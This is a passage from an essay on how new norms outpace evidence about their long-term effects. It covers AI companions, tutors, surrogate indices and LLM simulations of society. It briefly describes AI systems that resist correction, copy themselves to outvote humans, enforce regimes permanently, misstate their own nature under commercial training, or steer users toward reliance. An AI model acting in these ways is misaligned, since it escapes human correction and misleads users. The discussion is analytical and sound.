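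MacAskill and Moorhouse give much more evidence about technology than about norms, and one of their main points is a reason to doubt that norms will change faster. If people cannot argue or legislate any faster, their norms may not change much faster either. They would then be following old norms in conditions where nobody had tried them, which is the problem Dewey saw in industrial America. The nursery model treats this problem the same way as changing norms too hastily. But people who change their norms too hastily should slow down and compare results, while people whose norms have fallen behind need to try new ones sooner.

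MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe ways in which AI could make choices permanent. A regime could rely on the support of permanently loyal AI systems. Two countries could have machines enforce a treaty forever, even if both came to regret it. Religious parents might one day alter their children's minds to make it almost impossible for the children to lose their faith. These are predictions about future technology, and the methods they describe are more drastic than the feedback loops in the models of lock-in.

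Choices can also become hard to undo in a more ordinary way. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that companies are building AI into search engines and other common tools before anyone understands its long-term effects. He connects this with a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change.

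### Young people and AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to as they might to a friend or partner. Common Sense Media, an American charity that reviews media for families, reported in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (July 2025) that 72 per cent of American teenagers had used one at least once. The technology was then less than three years old. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion by October 2026. More than a third of nine-year-olds had done so, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

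The figures depend heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 only 16 per cent of American teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 33 per cent of the more than 16,000 young people Gallup surveyed around the world had an AI companion. Common Sense Media's 72 per cent includes everyone who had tried a companion even once, and its definition covered role-playing with characters from shows, games or books. Still, NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children say they use chatbots for help with homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

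Randomised trials of AI companions have lasted for weeks or months. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes one of the longest, in which Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo followed 120 severely lonely college students in China for five months. Half the students followed a detailed plan of regular personal conversations with the companion app Replika, and the rest had access to counselling and mental health events. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. But the students rated their own loneliness and probably knew which result the researchers hoped for.

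A much larger trial found harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those in the AI group enjoyed the conversations. But Fréget, Reshef and Senik found that after the 28 days this group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often.

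The two trials may not conflict. Severely lonely students with a careful plan may benefit from company that most adults can get elsewhere. The French participants also spent less time with friends and family, so the chatbot may have replaced better company.

Giving up AI may reduce loneliness. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which participants gave up AI for two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, and a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if abstaining had no effect. The gap between the groups' daily reports of social behaviour also widened over the two weeks, so a longer trial might have found a larger effect.

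Other trials found little effect in either direction. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that first-year students who chatted with a supportive chatbot for two weeks became no less lonely than students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students who texted a randomly chosen classmate did become less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days, and loneliness did not differ overall between the groups. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of talking to a chatbot in a four-week trial of 981 people and found no significant differences between them. Everyone in that trial used the chatbot, so it could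 not show whether they would have been better off without it.

Studies without random assignment have run for about a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion platform Character.AI and reached 439 again about twelve months later. Those who went on using chatbots more intensively, or confiding in them more, tended to have lower well-being. Spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of this link. But the study measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so people who already had less company may have turned to chatbots more. Nearly two thirds of the original participants had also dropped out.

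Another study followed people for a year to test whether loneliness leads to chatbot use, chatbot use leads to loneliness, or both. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that lonely people tended to seek company from chatbots and that this may have made them lonelier over time. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people also tended to turn to chatbots, but the study did not find that this left them less connected later. The researchers urged caution.

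We can learn very little from these studies about how a child who is twelve in 2026 will get on with friends, partners or colleagues at thirty, in 2044. The largest trial enrolled adults, and the longest enrolled college students. Children also now talk to far more capable systems than the one Lu and Guo tested, a version of Replika built on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

The trials also changed the habits of a few people while most of those around them carried on as before. The effect of a practice may depend on how many other people have adopted it, as with communal sleeping in the kibbutz. A student who uses a chatbot for a fortnight can still text her friends, but if most of her class spent their evenings talking to chatbots, fewer friends might be free to reply.

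Teenagers can use AI companions without following a new norm. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of teenagers who used companions said they spent more time with real friends than with the companions, and 67 per cent found conversations with AI less satisfying than those with people. Common Sense Media (2026) found that more than four in ten children aged 9 to 17 had never had a parent or guardian talk to them about AI safety. Many families seem to have no shared norm yet for this new practice. One could still form without anyone choosing it, if children grow up seeing that their friends confide in chatbots and nobody objects.

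One company has already reversed a choice about AI companions. The researcher Michael Robb notes that Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits alleged links to teenage suicides. The lawsuits were the kind of early complaint that Dewey thought people should take seriously, and they led to action within a few years. A slower harm, such as growing up less able to make friends, would be much harder to bring to court.

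### AI tutors

Researchers can measure some results of AI tutoring quickly because pupils take tests every few weeks. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI tutors planned their own lessons and wrote the practice problems. Over two months in the summer of 2026, AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, which the researchers defined as gains differing by less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

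*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI tutor called Medly with pupils revising for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils usually take at 16. Pupils with the tutor scored about 2.6 marks more than those who revised as usual, a gain of 0.33 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). But about 31 per cent missed the final test, and more of them were in the control group, which may have distorted the comparison.

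A school can therefore find out within a term whether a particular tutor helps with revision. Judging a norm that children should do most of their learning with an AI will take much longer, because it depends on whether they can later learn without one, whether they stay interested in a subject, and perhaps how they get on with teachers and classmates. In the Tennessee pre-kindergarten trial, children in the program were ahead after a year but behind by the sixth grade, a reversal that a two-month trial could not have detected.

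### How people should treat AI systems

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, which took effect on 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their welfare matters for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, objects that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He also argues that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

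Researchers could test Suleyman's second point by training similar models with and without such statements and comparing how well they accept correction. They could also study whether people who abuse chatbots become crueller to other people, although that might take years. But following the ban, even for fifty years, will not show whether the models can suffer, because there is no agreement on what would count as evidence.

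The models' own statements are poor evidence too. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that companies have commercial reasons to distort what models say about themselves. Customers want companions that seem to have feelings. But companies also want to avoid awkward moral questions, so they could train models to deny being conscious or to say they like to serve. Mill distrusted the testimony of wives for a similar reason. He expected better evidence once women could speak freely, but it is not clear what speaking freely would mean for a model whose preferences all come from its training.

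People also disagree about how to describe AI systems. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They identify three main debates in how people make sense of AI, one of which is whether to see an AI system as a tool or as something like a mind. Someone who sees a chatbot as a tool will see little reason for a rule against cruelty to it.

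*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) proposes setting aside the question of consciousness and treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities, which a community can grant separately for practical reasons. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage it has caused, because the owners may be abroad or hard to identify. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, partly because the local Māori regard it as an ancestor. Neither required anyone to believe that the ship or river was conscious. Similarly, a court might seize the funds of an AI agent that had outlived its owner and then caused harm, even if the agent had no right to vote.

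This approach suits a society that must act before it can settle the deeper question. People can try one right or duty at a time, in one setting, and revise it when they see how it works. Within a few years, they could learn whether seizing an AI agent's funds gets its victims paid.

An arrangement can be useful to the people who make it and terrible for those it leaves out, as slavery was. If some AI systems can suffer, rules that work well for humans may be very bad for those systems. Leibo and colleagues think people should drop distinctions that make no practical difference, but whether a being suffers makes a large difference to that being. Anderson's remedy for this kind of bias is to give everyone affected a say, which requires people to decide first whether AI systems are among those affected.

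Some of these arrangements may also be harder to revise than they look. Leibo and colleagues imagine a community in which an AI has tutored the children and advised the leaders for generations, until people regard it as an ancestor. Few of them would then be willing to reconsider its status. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if every copy of an AI system had a vote, most political power would go to the systems that copied themselves fastest. Humans who later thought this was a mistake could be outvoted when they tried to correct it.

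### How far use has run ahead of observation

The table compares the time in use by early December 2026 with the length of the studies.

| Practice or norm | Time in use | Length of observation | When the main results could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people confiding in AI companions | About 4 years for most products, 8 for Replika | 5 months in a randomised trial, about 12 months in surveys | Early 2040s, when today's ten-year-olds are in their mid-twenties |
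| Learning with an AI tutor based on a chatbot | About 4 years | About 2 months in a randomised trial | Early 2040s |
| Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models | About 3 weeks | At most 3 weeks | Unclear, because people disagree about what evidence would count |

The table shows that AI companions and tutors spread before anyone could know their long-term effects. This is expected with any new practice that affects children, because nobody can observe its long-term effects without some children taking part. It matters more how many children take part before the evidence comes, and whether people can still change course when it does.

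### Why change may be slower

Wide use of AI does not necessarily mean that people's habits have changed much. Klenk cites research finding that generative AI spread through workplaces faster than the personal computer or the internet did, but millions of people can try a free tool in a week without changing how they do their jobs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguish the invention of AI methods from the building of products, and both from the slower process by which people and organisations adapt to those products. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Anthis and colleagues also note that computers came into use in the 1970s and 1980s, long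 before they produced dramatic gains in productivity.

Tutoring fits this account. Anthis and colleagues report that by 2011 an older kind of computer tutor had matched human tutors in isolated experiments. Fifteen years later, human teachers still run nearly all classrooms.

But these delays come largely from organisations, which don't control many of the norms that take longest to judge. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before it changes how it treats patients, while a thirteen-year-old who wants to talk to a chatbot about a quarrel needs only a phone. Norms of friendship and upbringing may therefore change faster than norms of work, even though their results take longer to appear. MacAskill expects change to be uneven in public life too, with private companies handing decisions to AI well before governments do.

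### The pill, social networks and AI

Long before AI, people adopted new technologies without knowing their social effects, as they did with the contraceptive pill. American regulators approved it in 1960, and millions of women were soon taking it. In 2002 the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz published evidence in *The Power of the Pill* that the pill had helped young women marry later and train as doctors and lawyers. That was 42 years after its approval, a longer delay than for the Norwegian nurseries. By then norms about sex, marriage and women's careers had changed a great deal, and few people would have gone back to the old ones.

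So adopting a technology before its results are known can turn out well. Some early feedback helped in the case of the pill. By the late 1960s researchers had linked it to blood clots, and manufacturers lowered the dose of oestrogen. People learned of this physical harm, and could correct it, decades before economists had good evidence on how the pill affected careers.

Social networks are a closer comparison, since companies also brought them to teenagers through screens. Common Sense Media (2026) compares the spread of generative AI with teenagers' use of social networks in 2009, about three years after Facebook's launch by its count. Seven in ten teenagers had used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The charity cautions that the surveys used different ages and definitions, but concludes that AI is spreading at least as fast. If so, AI is spreading moderately faster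 than social networks did, but much less than ten times as fast.

AI may still be harder to learn from. Women who took the pill in 1965 and in 1970 were using much the same kind of drug, so evidence about one group was relevant to the other. But companies replace chatbots every few months, so a twenty-year study will describe products that no longer exist. AI is also entering school, work and friendship at the same time, so researchers will find it hard to tell which change affected a child. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace of technological change, other new technologies will make this even harder.

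People may also ask chatbots whether to rely on them, which was not possible with the pill. A chatbot whose maker profits from heavy use is not impartial on that question, even if much of its advice is good.

Researchers also had better comparison groups for the pill than they have for AI. American states gave young unmarried women access to the pill at different times, and Goldin and Katz used those differences to estimate its effects. A new chatbot can reach most of the world on the same day. By June 2026 only 14 per cent of American children aged 9 to 17 had never used AI, and their families probably differ from the rest in other ways.

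## Whether the wait can be shortened

A ten-year-old cannot reach thirty any sooner, but people would not have to wait for the results if they could predict in 2028 how today's ten-year-olds will be living in 2046. In the nursery model, a learner who predicts correctly has no gap, however fast conditions change. Researchers have looked for such predictions in early measurements, AI systems that stand in for people, and historical texts. If prediction fails, people can still run more trials at once or avoid committing themselves until the results arrive.

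### Predicting late results from early ones

A single early outcome, such as a test score, can be a misleading proxy for a later one. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome. They use data from a recent trial, in which only the early outcomes are known, and older records of other people that include both early and late outcomes.

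Call the early outcomes S, people's background characteristics X and the late outcome Y. The method has two steps:

1. index(S, X) = the average Y of people in the old records who have the same S and X
2. estimated late effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

In the simplest version, the index is a weighted sum. Suppose a reading programme raises test scores by four points and attendance by two days a year. If each extra point in the old records goes with $100 more in yearly earnings at age thirty, and each extra day with $50 more, the programme's estimated effect on earnings at that age is $500 a year.

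The trial has to compare similar groups, which a lottery ensures. The method needs two further assumptions. Under *surrogacy*, the programme affects later outcomes only through the early ones, so among people with the same S and X, those who had the programme do no better or worse in later life than those who did not. If the programme also made children more confident, and this raised their earnings without affecting their scores or attendance, the estimate would miss that gain. Under *comparability*, people in the trial have the same prospects as people in the old records with the same S and X.

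Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California that began in the 1980s. Researchers had assigned people by lottery and followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the later results from Riverside County and built an index from 13,725 people in three other places. They then used the index to predict the programme's effect on the share of the nine years that people in Riverside spent in work. The true effect was 6.4 percentage points.

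| Quarters of early data | Effect so far (percentage points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first but faded. After six quarters, anyone who expected the early gain to last would have predicted nearly twice the true average effect over nine years, while the index's prediction was almost exactly right. The test was slightly easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters already observed. By a rough calculation, the index predicted an effect of 5.0 points for the remaining 30 quarters, and the true figure was 5.3.

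Athey and colleagues could also test their assumptions because they had the late results. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that surrogacy failed, but comparability did fail. People in Riverside worked about 1.1 percentage points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record and background. This did little damage, probably because it affected the treatment and control groups alike and so cancelled out. Someone with only the early data could not have run either test. Without assuming comparability, the early data would have been consistent with any effect from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4.

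Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of indices of early results that have already predicted late results correctly. Companies can do this quickly. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index using little more than a month of data matched the effect on revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines a short-run effect as one measured after seven days or the length of a typical experiment. A company with an 18-month horizon can check its index several times in a decade, while researchers who study how children turn out can check theirs about once a generation.

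### When the old link no longer holds

Athey and colleagues give an example of how an index can fail. In the past, people who clicked on an advertisement were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. A company then tries a clickbait advertisement, which attracts many clicks from people who don't want the product, and the index wrongly predicts a rise in sales. Adding a second proxy, such as time spent on the website, reduces the error but may not remove it.

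A new way of life can have the same effect on measures of childhood. Suppose that among people who grew up before chatbots, children who said at twelve that they were rarely lonely tended to have close friendships at thirty. They were rarely lonely because they had friends, and having friends taught them how to keep friends. A child who is rarely lonely because she talks to an AI companion gives the same survey answer, but she may not have had the same practice at keeping friends. If so, the old records would not be a good basis for predicting that she will have close friendships at thirty.

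More recent records would help, but none exist, because researchers can link what people were like at twelve with how they live at thirty only for people who are already thirty. People who are thirty in 2026 were twelve in 2008, before any child had used a modern chatbot. For any norm of upbringing, the records are at least as old as the delay that the index is meant to avoid. This matters little if childhood changes slowly, but if it changes as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the index will be least reliable when people most need it.

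Early outcomes can also be misleading about long-term effects. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases people's short-term use of a product but makes them less likely to stay with it. Tennessee's pre-kindergarten classes showed a similar pattern. In Moving to Opportunity, an index based on the younger children's outcomes in adolescence would probably have missed their later gains. Statistical methods can address some of these problems, such as unmeasured influences on the outcomes (*The Proximal Surrogate Index*, 2026), but they can't supply the missing records of adults who grew up under the new norm.

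### AI stand-ins for people

Researchers can also use a language model to simulate the people in an experiment. They give the model a description of a person and the material that person would see, and it generates answers to the survey. Stanford University (2025) quotes the researcher Anthis, who hopes such simulations "can keep pace" with a rapidly changing society.

*Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) reports a large test of this idea, using 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. GPT-4 predicted the results about as accurately as the pooled forecasts of people. It also did well on studies that were unpublished when its training data ended, so it was not simply reproducing results from that data. It was less accurate on a second set of 15 very large studies, but still about as accurate as pooled expert forecasts.

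GPT-4 was better at ranking the effects than at judging their size, which it consistently overestimated. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, rechecked 156 effects that the original researchers had expected to find. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. But only 58 of the predictions fell within a fifth of a standard deviation of the human result. Predicting no effect every time would have come that close in 72 cases, because many of the real effects were small. GPT-4's predictions still contained some information about the effects, since 16 of them were close enough where a prediction of zero was not, and chance would explain fewer than two of these. Scaling down its predictions raised the number that were close enough to 76.

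Other tests have had similarly mixed results. *The AI interviewer* reports that language models predicted the outcomes of 276 economic field experiments with about 78 per cent accuracy. It also reports that when GPT-4 played the participants in 154 psychology experiments, it reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Norms are likely to interact in this way. For example, a rule about nurseries may work well only with a certain rule about parents' working hours. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that the field-experiment predictions have blind spots where gender, ethnicity or norms are involved.

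One of Shao and colleagues' own tests concerned a norm. In the original experiment, researchers told some of 4,003 Americans that 79 per cent of the country thinks people should try to fight global warming. This raised people's estimates of how many others support climate action by 0.351 standard deviations. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulated the same people, their estimates rose by only 0.065, less than a fifth as much. The simulation correctly predicted that those who had underestimated support the most would change their answers the most, but a forecaster who relied on it would have badly underestimated the size of the change.

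Models' predictions will probably become more accurate. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a small model was trained on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, its predictions for studies it had not seen fitted the distribution of people's answers 26 per cent better than before. But survey experiments usually measure what people say within minutes of reading something, so a model could predict all of them perfectly and still be wrong about how someone's childhood affects their marriage.

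### Simulated lives and simulated societies

In *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation*, Ming (2025) tried to simulate whole lives. Ming created 2,500 imaginary people and made four copies of each. One copy received resilience training at age six and another at eighteen, while the other two received a sham version at the same ages. In each simulated year, a language model described how the person responded to an event, such as losing a job, and a second program turned the description into changes in wealth, health and other measures. Simulating all 10,000 lives up to age 65 cost about $1,900.

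In the simulation, training at age six raised wealth at 65 by 43 per cent, and training at eighteen raised it by 20 per cent. But the "training" was a permanent instruction to treat setbacks as chances to learn and to look for something useful to do, whereas a real child may forget a course within a year. The simulation therefore assumed that the training had a lasting effect on how people cope, which is much of what a long trial would need to find out.

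Ming checked the simulation against known links between resilience and later outcomes. More resilient people in the simulation had a 13 per cent lower risk of death, in line with earlier research. They were also 24 per cent wealthier, more than double the gain in earnings usually reported. However, the model drew on summaries of 3,917 research articles during the simulation, so some agreement with the literature was to be expected. Ming recommends using the method to generate hypotheses for real studies, not to predict the future.

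*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines something closer to a norm. The researchers simulated a band of hunter-gatherers who can gather plants, hunt together, share food, rob one another and have children. Some agents care only about themselves, some only about their kin, some about everyone, and some about everyone who shows the same concern in return. The researchers observed which kind survived and reproduced.

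This is an easy way to try out a rule such as "share only with those who share", and a researcher can rerun it with scarcer food or weaker memories. It has two weaknesses as evidence about people. First, Zhou and colleagues support it by noting that its results resemble established theories, but the language model was probably trained on those theories. Second, survival is a poor measure of whether a norm is good, as it was for American communes and in Hanson's account of cultural selection.

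Nobody seems to have checked a simulation of this kind against how a real norm turned out decades later. The closest test used historical events. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a language model only on English text from before 1931 and measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events were to the model. Surprise increased for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some later facts had leaked into the training text, including some about the United Nations.

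Researchers could use a model like this for a fairer test. Kibbutzim had begun having children sleep in communal houses a few years before 1931. Researchers could ask the model how those children would fare and compare its answers with what later studies found. They would first need to remove the leaks, and they would need to repeat the test with many other norms, since a single correct answer could be luck. They would also need better models. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that no model it tested could yet represent the period from 1831 to 1930 fully persuasively.

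Even a model that passed such tests might do worse in future, because language models now advise parents and in 1931 none did. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that AI makes it easier to describe a culture but harder to predict how it will change, because AI systems now take part in it.

### Nine centuries of text

People might also learn to predict moral change from its history. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, most of it in English. They trained two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3 on the writing of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and used them as stand-ins for the people of the time. They measured each model's values on 19 scales, using questions about moral dilemmas and views of the world.

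Qiu and colleagues set three tasks for an AI system that observes these stand-ins century by century: keeping up with their values as they change, predicting what the values will become, and influencing them without holding them back. The last task tests for lock-in, which the researchers want to prevent because they worry that AI systems trained on today's opinions will reinforce today's moral mistakes.

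The evidence for making predictions is thin. Nine centuries give only eight century-to-century changes, largely within the English-speaking world. For most of that time the writers were a small, privileged part of the population, so the texts contain little from the people who had most to complain about. The medieval stand-ins may also be too modern, because Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any text from the thirteenth century.

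A more basic problem is that the framework's measure of progress makes later values better by definition. In the prediction task, a system scores better the closer its values are to those of later centuries, and the latest centuries count most. If people had become steadily crueller since 1221, a system that predicted the cruelty would get a high score for moral progress. The measure also makes present values the standard for judging past ones, although Qiu and colleagues built the framework because they think the present has moral blind spots.

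Predicting a moral change does not show whether it is an improvement. Someone in 1700 who foresaw that Europeans would turn against slavery would still have needed the reasons for the change, such as what slaves said about their lives, to know whether it was right. Anderson's idea of judging a moral change by the process behind it suggests a more useful task. A system could learn to distinguish changes that followed from evidence or the correction of a bias from those that followed from fashion or force. People would have to label the historical examples first, and they would disagree about many of them.

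Good predictions could still save time. If a system could reliably predict that people would drop a norm after living with it for thirty years, and why, they might avoid trying it. But they would first have to establish that its forecasts were reliable, and checking forecasts of this kind takes thirty years.

### Many trials at once

Mill's remedy was variety. Communities can try different rules side by side without having to forecast the results. The counties in the job-training study did something a little like this. Riverside pushed people to take any job, while the others put more weight on training. Researchers could compare the two approaches over the same period, but they still had to wait nine years for the long-term results.

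One community for each norm is not enough, because communities differ in other ways. The number needed depends on how large the norm's effect is compared with those other differences. Even under the same norm, communities would vary in an outcome such as the share of thirty-year-olds in work. If norms are assigned by lottery, researchers need about 16 communities for each norm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as one standard deviation of that variation, and about 63 for an effect half as large. The United States, with 50 states, could compare two or three norms with large effects, but not ten with moderate effects. Towns or school districts would allow more comparisons, but people move between them more easily, which mixes the effects of different norms.

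Parallel trials also make the surrogate index more useful. If twenty districts try different rules and researchers follow all the children, they can learn which early measurements predicted the late results under every rule and which did so only under some. The next generation could then rely with more confidence on the measurements that worked under every rule.

The communities also have to remain different until the results arrive, so some must keep a rule whose early results look bad. Officials would find this hard to defend to parents, and it would be wrong if the early results showed serious harm, just as it would have been wrong to keep slavery in Jamaica for comparison. Parallel trials suit questions where reasonable people disagree and families can leave, such as the age at which children start school.

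### Keeping the choice open

If the results can't come sooner, people can try to stay free to act on them. One way is to give a rule an expiry date. In 1965 the British Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder under a law that would lapse in July 1970 unless both Houses voted to keep it, which they did in December 1969. Five years was long enough to see whether the number of murders rose sharply. A US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, expired after ten years. It had exempted guns and magazines that people already owned, and there were so many of these that the researcher Christopher Koper, in a 2004 evaluation for the government, thought it too early to judge the ban's effect on gun crime.

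An expiry date therefore works best when it falls after the main results are in. For a norm of upbringing that could mean thirty years, by which time few people would remember that the rule was meant to be temporary. A shorter period forces people to decide on early evidence, which was misleading about the effects on children in several of the reforms researchers have followed. Temporary rules also make it hard to plan. A couple deciding whether one of them should give up work needs to know what the law on divorce will be in fifteen years. Informal norms, such as whether it is normal for a child to confide in a chatbot, can't be given an expiry date.

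Staged adoption avoids some of these problems by introducing a change in a few places first. Sweden began trying out nine-year comprehensive schools in some municipalities in 1949, and in 1962 its parliament decided to introduce them everywhere. The economists Costas Meghir and Mårten Palme later used the staggered introduction to estimate the reform's effect on pupils' earnings, and found gains for those whose fathers had little education. They published their results in 2005, 43 years after parliament's decision.

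Adopting a norm in stages delays its benefits for most people if it turns out to be good. Suppose a country with 500,000 births a year tries a new norm on a tenth of its children for 25 years. If the norm is harmful, 1.25 million children suffer from it instead of 12.5 million. If it is good, 11.25 million children miss the benefit. Whether staged adoption is worthwhile depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad a mistake would be. It is easier to justify when the harm would be severe or permanent.

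MacAskill would apply the same idea to society as a whole. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues for a "morally exploratory world", arranged so that better norms and institutions tend to win out over time. He wants people to delay irreversible decisions, allow political experiments, and protect free speech and fairly free migration, so that they can argue for a way of life or move to one they prefer. This is close to Mill's view and has the same difficulty with upbringing, since children do not choose where their parents take them. People may also move for higher wages rather than better norms, as the most productive kibbutz members did. MacAskill also accepts that such a society would have to entrench some rules, such as toleration, to stop anyone from ending the exploration.

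In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that once humanity is safe from extinction and similar disasters, it should begin a "long reflection", in which people would work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. Even a century would be a small part of the time that humanity might have ahead of it. But people alive during the reflection might have to do without technologies that could cure or enrich them.

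Somebody would also have to enforce the delay. Hanson objects that small choices by many people can add up, within a few decades, to changes too deep to reverse, so preventing irreversible change would mean controlling much of ordinary life. A government strong enough to do that could itself become irreversible. Ord's proposal might withstand this objection if it restrained only a few drastic steps, such as handing permanent control of a state to AI systems, and left people free to change how they work, marry and bring up children. It would need to leave them that freedom anyway if Mill and Dewey were right, because people who only reflected would have no new results to reflect on.
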